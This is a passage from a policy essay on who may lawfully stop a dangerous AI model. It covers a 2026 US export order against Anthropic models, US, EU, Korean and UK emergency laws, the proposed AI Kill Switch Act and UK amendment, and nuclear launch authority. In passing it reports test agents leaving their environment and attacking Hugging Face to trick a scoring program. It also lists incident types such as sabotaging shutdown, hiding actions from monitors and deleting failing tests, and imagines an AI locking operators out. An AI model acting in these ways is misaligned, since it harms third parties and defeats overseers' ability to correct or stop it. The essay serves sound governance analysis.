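It is less clear that officials were unreasonable to act on the day. They had a report from a credible company, the model's maker had warned them about its abilities, and they had only Anthropic's word that other models could do the same. A pause of a few days to compare the models would have been fairly easy to defend, but an open-ended ban with no stated reasons was much harder. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, holds that there was no jailbreak, yet thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down. He also thinks the White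 House needs the power to demand this for a good reason, and should get some deference when it asserts an emergency.

### How the models came back

Lutnick restored access in stages. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the ban. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the June controls on both models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

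In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Under the conditions of the final letter, Anthropic committed to detecting and fixing security risks, working with the government on standards for releases, and reporting malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane was not neutral in the dispute, having represented Legion against the government, but those omissions matter to any developer.

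### A power without a standard

Both sides accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a model. Anthropic said so in its statement on the night of the order, and asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". They disagree about who should decide and on what evidence.

Formally, one cabinet member decided. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but "is informed" letters do not need their approval. Several other officials joined the calls with Anthropic, but the law did not require any of them to agree. This is close to sole authority, in which one person may give an order without anyone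 else's agreement.

Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said that the government had made its own assessment. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. If the report is right, the concern predated Jassy's call, which supports Kessler. But it may also mean that some officials had made up their minds before Amazon's evidence arrived.

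Congress had trouble getting information about the order. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They requested the technical evidence and asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who in the administration could decide to restore access, which was not clear from the statute.

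Companies comply anyway, because they fear the penalties and depend on the government's goodwill. Kessler told the committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model to approved customers. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

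An export order would, however, be a poor tool against a rogue AI. It restricts who may use or receive a model, and a company can obey it while the model keeps running. If Lutnick had sent the same letter to OpenAI in July, the company could have complied by keeping foreign staff away from the test, and the agents would have kept attacking Hugging Face. If a model copied itself to a server abroad, that might well be an illegal export, but the licence requirement would not stop it.

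The order could also have kept out people needed to fix the model. Rozenshtein points out that many of these researchers are foreign nationals, and controls on a model's weights may bar some of them. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees were not allowed to use Mythos 5. Anthropic complied with the order, but the shutdown came nine hours after the 1 pm call, which is a long time against agents as fast as those in the July attack.

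### Other American emergency powers

Several older statutes, all written for other emergencies, let federal or state officials act quickly against parts of the infrastructure that an AI depends on.

| Law | Who decides | What they must find | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The president declares the emergency; the energy secretary gives orders | An actual or imminent cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm that endangers the grid, or a physical attack on it | 15 days, renewable if the president renews the finding |
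| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy secretary | War, an electricity shortage or a similar emergency | Temporary; at most 90 days at a time if it conflicts with environmental law |
| Communications Act, section 706 | President | War or a threat of war for wired networks; any national emergency for radio | Wired: until six months after the war or threat ends. Radio: as long as the president sees fit |
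| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | An unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad | One year, renewable |
| Defense Production Act | President | A need connected with national defence | As long as Congress keeps the powers in force |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) | The state's grid operator, through utilities | An electricity shortage | As long as the shortage |

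Section 215A comes closest to a power to act against a rogue AI, but orders under it must protect or restore the reliability of the grid. If an AI were attacking the grid from a known data centre, the energy secretary could plausibly order a utility to disconnect the building, without notice or a hearing. The section would not apply if the same AI were attacking hospitals or banks. Lawyers could dispute even the grid case, because the statute requires a "malicious act". The July agents broke into Hugging Face to trick a scoring program, and it is unclear whether a court would call that malice.

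Section 202(c) allows the secretary to require companies to generate, deliver and exchange electricity, and Congress wrote it to maintain the power supply. An order to supply a hospital first might leave a data centre with less electricity, but an order meant solely to deny someone power would require a very strained reading of the text.

Texas has gone further in building the practical means to cut power to data centres. Under Senate Bill 6, new customers that use 75 megawatts or more, which includes many AI data centres, must install equipment that lets their utility cut them off when the grid runs short. The state's main grid operator can also tell these customers to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators. Switching to generators would not stop a rogue AI, but the cut-off equipment could be valuable if another law authorised its use for that purpose. These gaps help explain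 why Colgan and colleagues concluded that US officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's supply quickly.

Section 706 has the most sweeping language on networks. It lets the president close radio stations in a national emergency, but take over or shut down wired communications only in a war or under a "threat of war". In an emergency short of that, the president could arguably close mobile masts and satellite links but not the fibre cables that carry most internet traffic. This would give a president who wanted to shut the cables a reason to describe a home-grown rogue AI as a foreign attack. Congress wrote these provisions in the 1930s and 1940s, and lawyers dispute how far they cover the internet.

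A president might also be tempted to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows him or her to block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The threat must come at least substantially from outside the country, so an American company's model that escaped in California would not obviously qualify. The Act might help against an AI renting computers through foreign accounts. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the Act an even weaker basis for the June order than export law, partly because an amendment protects the free flow of "informational materials".

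The Defense Production Act mostly concerns production. It lets the president require companies to prioritise some orders, as happened with ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic, and allocate materials and facilities. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an inventive lawyer might argue that the president could allocate computing power away from a rogue AI. Mehra (2025) would probably object. She argues in *Executive Orders on AI* that President Biden overstretched the Act merely by making AI developers report on their models. An order to stop a model would go further.

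The Act could do more for the responders. It could give government orders for computing capacity priority over other customers' orders, and it allows rival companies to make crisis agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. AI developers could use such agreements to settle in advance how they would help one another contain an escaped system.

The newest document on the subject is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the action against Anthropic. It sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can show models to the government up to 30 days before release. Perez points out that the order does not name anyone who may halt a deployment, and that it expressly declines to authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

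A presidential memorandum issued three days later could make some systems harder to stop. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a passage directing national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. This makes military sense, because a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a battle. But if the system itself were the danger, the developer's engineers might have to find the right official before they could shut it down.

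A president who found no suitable statute might claim authority directly from the Constitution. Harry Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him almost two months later. In an AI emergency, a company would probably obey the order before challenging it in court.

### The European Union, South Korea and Britain

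The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This duty, which has yet to take effect, concerns how companies design their products and does not authorize officials to stop a system. Under other parts of the Act, national regulators can make a company withdraw a system that presents a risk, within 15 working days at most. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company that does not comply.

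That is a clearer basis for what Lutnick did in June, because the Act specifies which body decides and ties the stronger measures to an evaluation of the model. But the Act is still product-safety law. Withdrawing a model from the market does not necessarily mean switching it off, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before release, so it might not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model in July.

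South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization fits the problem better than anything in American law. It lets the head of a central government agency request an emergency stop of an AI technology or service to prevent urgent harm to people's lives or bodies. The provider must comply unless it has a justifiable reason to refuse. Any of several agencies can make the request, regardless of where the threat began. But the exception for justifiable reasons could lead to a dispute during an emergency, and the law might not cover an AI that was only stealing money or passwords, since it requires a threat to life or body.

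Britain has no AI-specific power, but its general emergency law is very broad. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the King can make emergency regulations on ministers' advice, and a senior minister can make them alone if arranging for the King to do so would cause serious delay. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, and existing laws must be too slow or too weak to deal with it. Damage to welfare includes disruption of energy, money or communications. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, presumably including closing a data centre. They expire after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them.

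The Act defines an emergency mainly by the damage it threatens, so a rogue AI could qualify whatever its origin or motive. The American statutes mostly list causes, such as war, foreign threats or electricity shortages, and may not cover an unexpected one. The drawback of Britain's approach is that it gives ministers enormous discretion. The government did not use the Act even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and drafting regulations under it could take too long to stop a fast-moving AI. The Communications Act 2003 provides a quicker, narrower measure by letting a minister direct the regulator Ofcom to suspend a network provider on grounds of public safety or national security.

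None of these laws applies to a data centre in another country. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, the British MP Al Carns complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost access because of a foreign government's decision. If the danger had been real and the US government had done nothing, the British government could have blocked access at home but could not have stopped the model from running abroad.

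### Perez's survey of laws and incidents

Perez looked for stopping powers more systematically. He studied the reported incidents of AI harm described earlier and surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Two language models coded the incidents separately under rules he had fixed in advance, which prevented him from adjusting the categories to suit the results. Comparing the two models exposes some errors, although models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

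His finding that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of cases is better evidence that people often lack a workable way to stop AI systems than of how often a rogue AI would go unstopped. Reported incidents are not a random sample. If an engineer ends a faulty run before it does harm, the case may never reach a database, so the true share of dangerous systems that somebody stops could be higher. In other cases, such as a fake image that spread within minutes, the harm may have been over before anyone could act. Judgements about whether a stop would have been possible also depend on what the published account included.

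Perez's distinction between missing authority and missing technical means is more useful for lawmakers. New legal powers would help most with informational, economic and societal harms, where the obstacle was mostly legal. With AI agents, a minister could have full authority to give an order that nobody was able to carry out. Congress faced a similar problem with trains, and in 1893 it required interstate railways to fit brakes that the driver could control.

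Only seven of the forty instruments contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. American state laws on AI mostly require reports, assessments or disclosures from companies. Perez surveyed only instruments written for AI, so his count excludes general emergency laws such as Britain's, and governments may have more power than it suggests. But he found that none of the forty fully covers how to coordinate a stop among the many companies that may control parts of a system, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. In June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department had to negotiate the restart as they went along.

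## Laws proposed to assign the power

In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed laws specifying who could order an AI shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. A British amendment would have let ministers take a similar power over data centres. By early December, neither chamber of Congress had passed the American bill, and the British government had rejected the amendment.

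Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the American bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, said that no existing law guarantees that companies can stop a system that escapes their control. Congress's official record of the bill, H.R. 9917, still shows only the July version. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

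### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, "acting through" the Director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block an order. This is closer to sole authority than to concurrence, which would require another official to agree.

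The bill applies to a company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the system, giving it less compute or disabling one of its abilities. Another option is to move whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. This could greatly reduce harm to bystanders because a hospital, for example, could keep working with last year's model while engineers investigated the new one.

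After determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would then check that it had done so, visiting the site if necessary. The Secretary would also have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

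A company that objected to an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued it to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The first independent review would come from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., where the company could file a challenge within 60 days of the order.

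The bill sets no expiry date for an order, whereas the energy secretary's emergency orders to protect the grid are limited to 15 days. It also sets no conditions for restarting the system, so a company might have to negotiate the return of its model, as Anthropic did in June.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company the bill covers, 25 days of fines at that rate would equal a year's revenue from the system. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day. But the Secretary could impose fines only after giving notice and the opportunity for a hearing, which is too slow to stop anything during an emergency. Asking the Attorney General to sue would be faster. The bill does not let officials enter a building and switch off the machines themselves.

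It also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a late report or a faulty log. But read literally, it would also excuse a company whose shutdown control failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it within 30 days of discovering the failure.

### What counts as an incident

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident, which count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

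- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from the tools meant to monitor it or shut it down.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

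The last definition is much broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because it applies even when people could easily regain control. If an AI office assistant deleted a failing software test so that its work appeared to pass, it would arguably have pursued an unintended goal, and the Secretary could call that a loss of control. Only the second kind of incident has to involve a minimum level of harm.

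An advantage of this breadth is that the Secretary could issue an order before anyone was hurt. The bill requires that an incident "has occurred", but catching a model hiding its actions from a monitor could be enough. The drawback is that the Secretary could also intervene over something trivial, restrained only by the requirement of proportionality. The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's decision that an incident has happened.

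The words "has occurred" would restrict the Secretary more if the danger came from people or had not yet materialised. The June order was based on a report that users could get around a model's safeguards. The model had not pursued a goal of its own, so the Act would probably not have authorised that order. The Act also would not let the Secretary delay a model's release because laboratory tests had shown the model to be dangerous. It mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only when describing the measures that companies might have to be ready to take. The Secretary could require companies to prepare for that risk, but could not give an emergency order because of it.

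### The July attack, an unreleased model and an escaped copy

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were supposed to be taking a test. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article against the bill, points out that the testing exclusion would leave out the incidents that worried lawmakers. The bill's published text has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters were probably not thinking of this case.

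The government could still argue that the bill applied, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could answer that its exercise was at least "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Some exclusion is justified because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they would have a reason to test less if every successful test counted as an incident. Congress could keep that protection by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

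Even with better wording, the Act would not have helped during the attack. The Secretary can give an order only to the company responsible. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing which company was responsible, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Companies must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, which suits an investigation but is too slow for an emergency. An order might have been useful later in July, when OpenAI was still finding versions of the research model to shut down.

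OpenAI never meant to release that research model, so the bill's duties might not apply to it. The model could meet the definition of a covered technology, which depends only on the computing power used to develop it. But the definition of a covered company refers to a system that the company offers to others and earns money from. If a court applied those conditions to each system separately, OpenAI would have no duties concerning the research model. If it applied them to the company as a whole, OpenAI's commercial products would make the company responsible for the research model too. Under either reading, a developer that kept all its models for internal use would not be covered unless the Secretary changed the definition.

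An escaped copy would be even harder to deal with. In Colgan and colleagues' example, a mid-sized firm runs a licensed model on rented machines. The firm's revenue could well be below $500 million, and if so, the Secretary could not give it an order. The original developer would probably be large enough, but it has no control over the rented machines. The data centre's owner could unplug them, but a company that only rents out machines probably does not "operate" the AI system running on them. A cloud company that sells access to a frontier model through its own service would have a weaker case for claiming that it does not operate the system.

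The bill does not cover the companies that carry internet traffic and electricity. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for settling who should decide without working out how anyone would carry out the decision. That criticism applies to the bill when a copy of the AI has left its developer's machines. It applies less when the developer still controls the system, because the bill would require the developer to keep a working means of shutting it down.

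### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed a power aimed at data centres rather than AI developers. His new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, published as the UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. Eleven other MPs from several parties signed it. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

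The threshold is higher than in the American bill. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach of an important network or computer system, and that the breach posed a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before a catastrophe occurred. The power would apply whether the AI was acting by itself or under a criminal's direction.

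The clause also deals with problems that the American bill leaves open. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, have a secure channel for receiving it, and hold regular emergency exercises. They could not reopen until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent a repeat. The regulations could let officials close premises and switch off systems themselves if an operator failed to meet these requirements. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation. The minister would have to report the reasons for any shutdown to Parliament within seven days of ordering it.

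But the British clause has its own gap, because it covers only AI systems that a data centre has made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. It would not cover an unreleased model or, read literally, an escaped copy that runs on a rented machine and serves no users, even if officials knew where the machine was. Passing the clause would not by itself have created the power, because it only allows ministers to write regulations.

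Sobel spoke for his amendment in the Commons debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), but MPs passed the bill without it that day. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then took up the idea in the House of Lords, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported. He called the power a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected these calls in September, as Hale reported.

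In October, ministers proposed a milder amendment, intended to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) shows that the bill was close to the end of its passage by 24 November, when MPs were voting on changes from the Lords.

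The government may have thought it had enough power without Sobel's clause. Clause 43 of the bill lets the Secretary of State direct an organisation to take or stop an action to deal with a risk to national security. The bill also regulates data centres, so the Secretary of State could plausibly order one to be switched off. In September, according to the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), the government proposed extending the clause to more organisations that provide essential goods or services, and adding a power to make organisations stop using a risky supplier, including one based abroad. With that power, a minister could make a British hospital disconnect a dangerous American model, but the model would keep running in the United States.

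These general powers are more flexible than new clause 12, but less transparent. Ministers could order an organisation not to disclose a direction about a supplier. According to Hansard, a minister told MPs that the government would normally lay copies of clause 43 directions before Parliament, except where national security prevented it. The powers also lack Sobel's specific requirements for equipment and exercises, so a minister could have the legal authority to close a data centre where nobody had ever practised doing it.

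### Orders to infrastructure companies

Perez proposes an emergency power to order AI agents stopped at what he calls the infrastructure layer, which includes the cloud services they run on. These services may belong to a different company from the one that developed the model. He argues that control over agents is divided among many parties, so stopping one part may leave the rest running. The agent may also work around an attempt to stop it. He would therefore require every party that can halt an agent to keep that ability.

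This would fill the largest gap in the American bill. In the case of the rented machines, an official could order the data centre to act instead of trying to find a developer with access. Officials would also have a second option if a company's own controls failed.

However, a cloud company may know little about what its customers are running and could cut off the wrong one. It would also have to keep other customers' services working while it isolated the dangerous system. Perez's proposal partly addresses this by giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed for a stop. But the more companies an order covers, the more must receive it, check that it is genuine and act at roughly the same time.

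Perez also wants safeguards for when a stop fails, such as backup arrangements that do not depend on AI. He thinks governments should treat failures in complex systems as normal and prepare for them in this way even if AI companies slow down. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed coordinated checkpoints for developing more capable models, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez replies that a slower pace would not settle who can stop a system that is already running.

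### Unclear triggers and deciders

Public concern gives legislators a reason to act quickly. In a September poll, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) cite these figures in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* but warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

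The AI Kill Switch Act answers the first of these better than current law does. It names one official and lists the main actions that official may order. An order "may include" those actions, so it could presumably include others. It is unclear, for instance, whether the Secretary could stop a company from training a new model as well as from running an existing one.

The criticism is strongest on when to act. Roll Call reported that CISA would decide which incidents the bill covers, but the bill's annual updates apply only to companies and technologies, so the loose definition of loss of control would stay as Congress wrote it. According to CyberScoop's article, this leaves CISA too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk, and a company's revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous its agents are.

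Supporters can reply that drafters cannot foresee every dangerous behaviour, so a narrow law would fail in the first emergency they had not imagined. This is a good argument for defining an incident broadly, but not for letting the Secretary order the most severe measures over the least serious incidents. Congress could require stronger evidence for a complete shutdown than for a temporary slowdown. Sobel's test of reasonable grounds and a catastrophic risk would be a sensible model for the shutdown.

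### The shutdown mechanism as a target

A control that can stop a dangerous AI could also let an attacker stop a useful one. CyberScoop's article compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in the design the following year. The article says the comparison is imperfect, because the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. But if banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, an attacker who switched them off would do enormous damage.

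British MPs debating Sobel's amendment worried about a similar danger. The chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee told them that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Whoever controlled the switches might have been able to stop the countries' public transport.

The American bill, however, does not require a switch that the government can operate. An official would send the order to the company, whose staff would carry it out. Developers that host their own models can already do this, as Anthropic did in June, so an intruder with enough access could trigger a shutdown too. Emergency shutdown systems are also widespread in other dangerous industries. Feldgoise and colleagues cite refineries and chemical plants, where these systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous.

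The bill could still add some risk, because a duty to obey emergency orders promptly would give an attacker a reason to forge one. Unlike Sobel's clause, the bill does not require a secure way of sending orders. Congress could add that requirement and make companies keep the shutdown controls separate from the systems that ordinary staff and AI agents use.

Another objection is that the switch would fail when people most needed it. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Bambauer and Nguyen, Washington Examiner, 2026) imagines an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. It argues that lawmakers should instead concentrate on testing, secure design and resilience. These measures would help, but they do not replace a means of stopping a system, since the July attack began during a test. The bill would require companies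 to keep their shutdown controls working, which should at least push them to consider how they might be locked out. The law cannot settle the engineering problem of whether they could build a control that a very capable AI could not disable.

CyberScoop's article also asks why a foreign government would buy American agents that Washington can order shut down. The June order had already raised this concern without a new law. On 16 June, the chair of the Commons technology committee cited the loss of access to Fable 5 as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on American suppliers. A statute with published rules and a right of appeal might reassure foreign customers more than an improvised export order, but neither would give them a say in the decision.

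### A cabinet secretary, the president or an expert agency

The best argument for reserving the decision for the president is that a shutdown could affect several parts of the government at once. The armed forces might depend on the model that the Homeland Security Secretary wanted to stop, and the bill does not require the Secretary to consult the Pentagon. A president could settle such a conflict and would answer to voters for the result. But most of the bill's measures are among the easier ones to reverse, and sending every order to restrict a model through the White House would waste time. The president would still have considerable influence through the power to dismiss a cabinet secretary.

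An expert agency would be better able to judge the evidence. The June dispute depended on technical facts that specialists could have checked, including whether weaker models could find the same software flaws. One candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, though according to CyberScoop it has yet to finish its security standards for AI agents. An agency protected from political pressure would also be harder to hold responsible if it wrongly shut down a service that millions of people used.

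The bill would have the Secretary act through CISA's Director, an arrangement meant to combine political responsibility with expertise. It does not specify whether the Secretary could act through someone else if the Director refused to issue an order. If Congress meant to require the Director's agreement, it should state this in the bill. If the Director's role is only to carry out the Secretary's decision, CISA's expertise offers little protection against a bad one.

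The bill's consultation requirement could also cause trouble, because it makes no exception for an emergency in which the Commerce Secretary or the Director of National Intelligence cannot be reached. A company could argue that an order given without consulting both was invalid. The British government's proposed power over risky suppliers avoids this problem by requiring consultation only "so far as it is reasonably practicable". The same wording in the American bill would still require consultation when there was time, but would not delay an order because an official could not be reached.

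## The argument over who may launch nuclear weapons

The president of the United States may order the use of nuclear weapons at any time and for any reason, without anyone else's agreement. Legislators and scholars have been trying to change this since the early 1970s. Defenders of the arrangement answer that requiring a second person's consent could slow the response to an attack, and so make an attack more tempting.

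### How a launch order works

The details are secret, but former officials and researchers have published the outline. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) gives one of the fullest accounts. Blair is a critic of the system and co-founded Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons.

A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase that holds the war plans and a one-page picture of the main options. To consider a strike, the president would hold a secure conference call. Expected participants include the secretaries of defense and state, the national security adviser, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior military officer) and the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. The head of Strategic Command explains the options and their consequences. The president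 may then ask all, some or none of the others for advice.

Even this consultation can fail. Blair reports that in exercises and in real alerts over missiles from North Korea and elsewhere, word often reached key advisers too late. Sometimes none of them joined the call, leaving only the president and the head of Strategic Command.

Staff in the Pentagon's war room listen in. When the president chooses an option, the staff ask for a code from the "biscuit", a card the president carries. This code proves who is speaking but does not unlock any weapons. The war room and its backup command centres hold the codes that do. The war room then sends the launch crews a message shorter than a tweet, containing the war plan, the starting time, a code to unlock the weapons and another code that must match one in the crew's safe.

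Preparing and sending that message takes a couple of minutes. Land-based missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president's order, and submarines could fire after about 15. Bombers would need roughly eight hours to get near their targets. These times assume the president picks a plan from the briefcase. A new plan could take hours or days to prepare.

A launch requires at least two officers to carry it out, and a "two-person rule" forbids anyone except the president to control a nuclear weapon alone. No equivalent rule applies to the decision to order a launch. Many people mistakenly believe that the Defense Secretary has to confirm the order. Blair traces this belief partly to a 1986 law that runs the chain of command through the Defense Secretary, but the same law lets the president direct otherwise.

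### What an officer may do with an illegal order

American officers must refuse illegal orders, including a nuclear launch order that violates the law of armed conflict. Under that law, an attack must be militarily necessary, must distinguish between military and civilian targets, and must not harm civilians out of proportion to its military purpose. In November 2017, General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and General John Hyten, its head at the time, said publicly that the military could refuse an illegal nuclear order.

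Kehler was less sure about what would happen next. When a Senate committee asked him whether the president could ignore a military lawyer's advice that an order was illegal, he replied that this would be a "very interesting constitutional situation" (Singh, 2018, *Unchecked and Unbalanced*). The president could also dismiss anyone who stood in the way.

Blair found the generals' assurances unconvincing. The war room normally sends the order directly to the launch crews and Strategic Command at the same time. The head of Strategic Command could try to cancel it but would almost certainly be too late. The generals also spoke only of illegal orders, but a legal order can still be terrible. Military lawyers have already approved the prepared plans for use in certain circumstances, including plans with hundreds of targets inside cities. An officer ordered to carry out one of those plans would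 have little reason to think the order illegal.

The crews are even less able to judge an order, because they receive only a short coded message that doesn't include the president's reasons for the attack. In *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018) doubt that anyone in the war room is responsible for checking whether an order is legal.

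Officials have improvised a check on the president at least once. In 1974, when President Nixon was drinking heavily and facing impeachment, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military chiefs to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on any emergency order from the president. Schlesinger had no legal power to do this. The 25th Amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet remove an unfit president, but the launch procedure would probably be over before they had finished.

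In *NC3 Decision Making*, a survey of nuclear command systems, the historian Wellerstein (2019) asks why people who trust the military to stop a mad order would not put that power in writing. He argues that the government should either admit that nobody should have a veto or decide who should. He thinks an informal veto may be the worst arrangement, because in a crisis neither the president nor a foreign enemy could tell whether an order would be carried out.

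### Civilian control and sole authority

Sole authority began as a restraint on the armed forces. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered the military not to use another atomic bomb without his explicit approval. The government adopted this as formal policy in 1948. Truman's administration assumed that generals would be keener than civilians to use the new weapon in a war. Wellerstein thinks they were probably right, at least until the end of the 1960s, because presidents several times held back more warlike military advisers. (Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan nevertheless gave some commanders permission in advance.)

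The legal basis for the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch is weaker than many people assume. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 lets the president move weapons from civilian to military custody, which is different from ordering their use. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to declare war. According to Wellerstein, the legal arguments for sole authority came after the practice and served to justify it.

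Speed became a reason later, as Soviet missiles cut warning time to minutes. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, describe this history in a 2019 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks. They argue the procedures still suit the Cold War better than the present.

Requiring two civilians to agree would serve the original purpose, keeping generals from controlling nuclear weapons, just as well as giving one person the decision. Wellerstein also points out that relying on the military to stop a reckless president reverses Truman's idea.

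### The case for sole authority

Whitlark argues in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations* that the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons should not be limited. A missile from the other side of the world could arrive in 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in 15. She argues that one person can respond faster than the 535 members of Congress and is better able to keep a secret.

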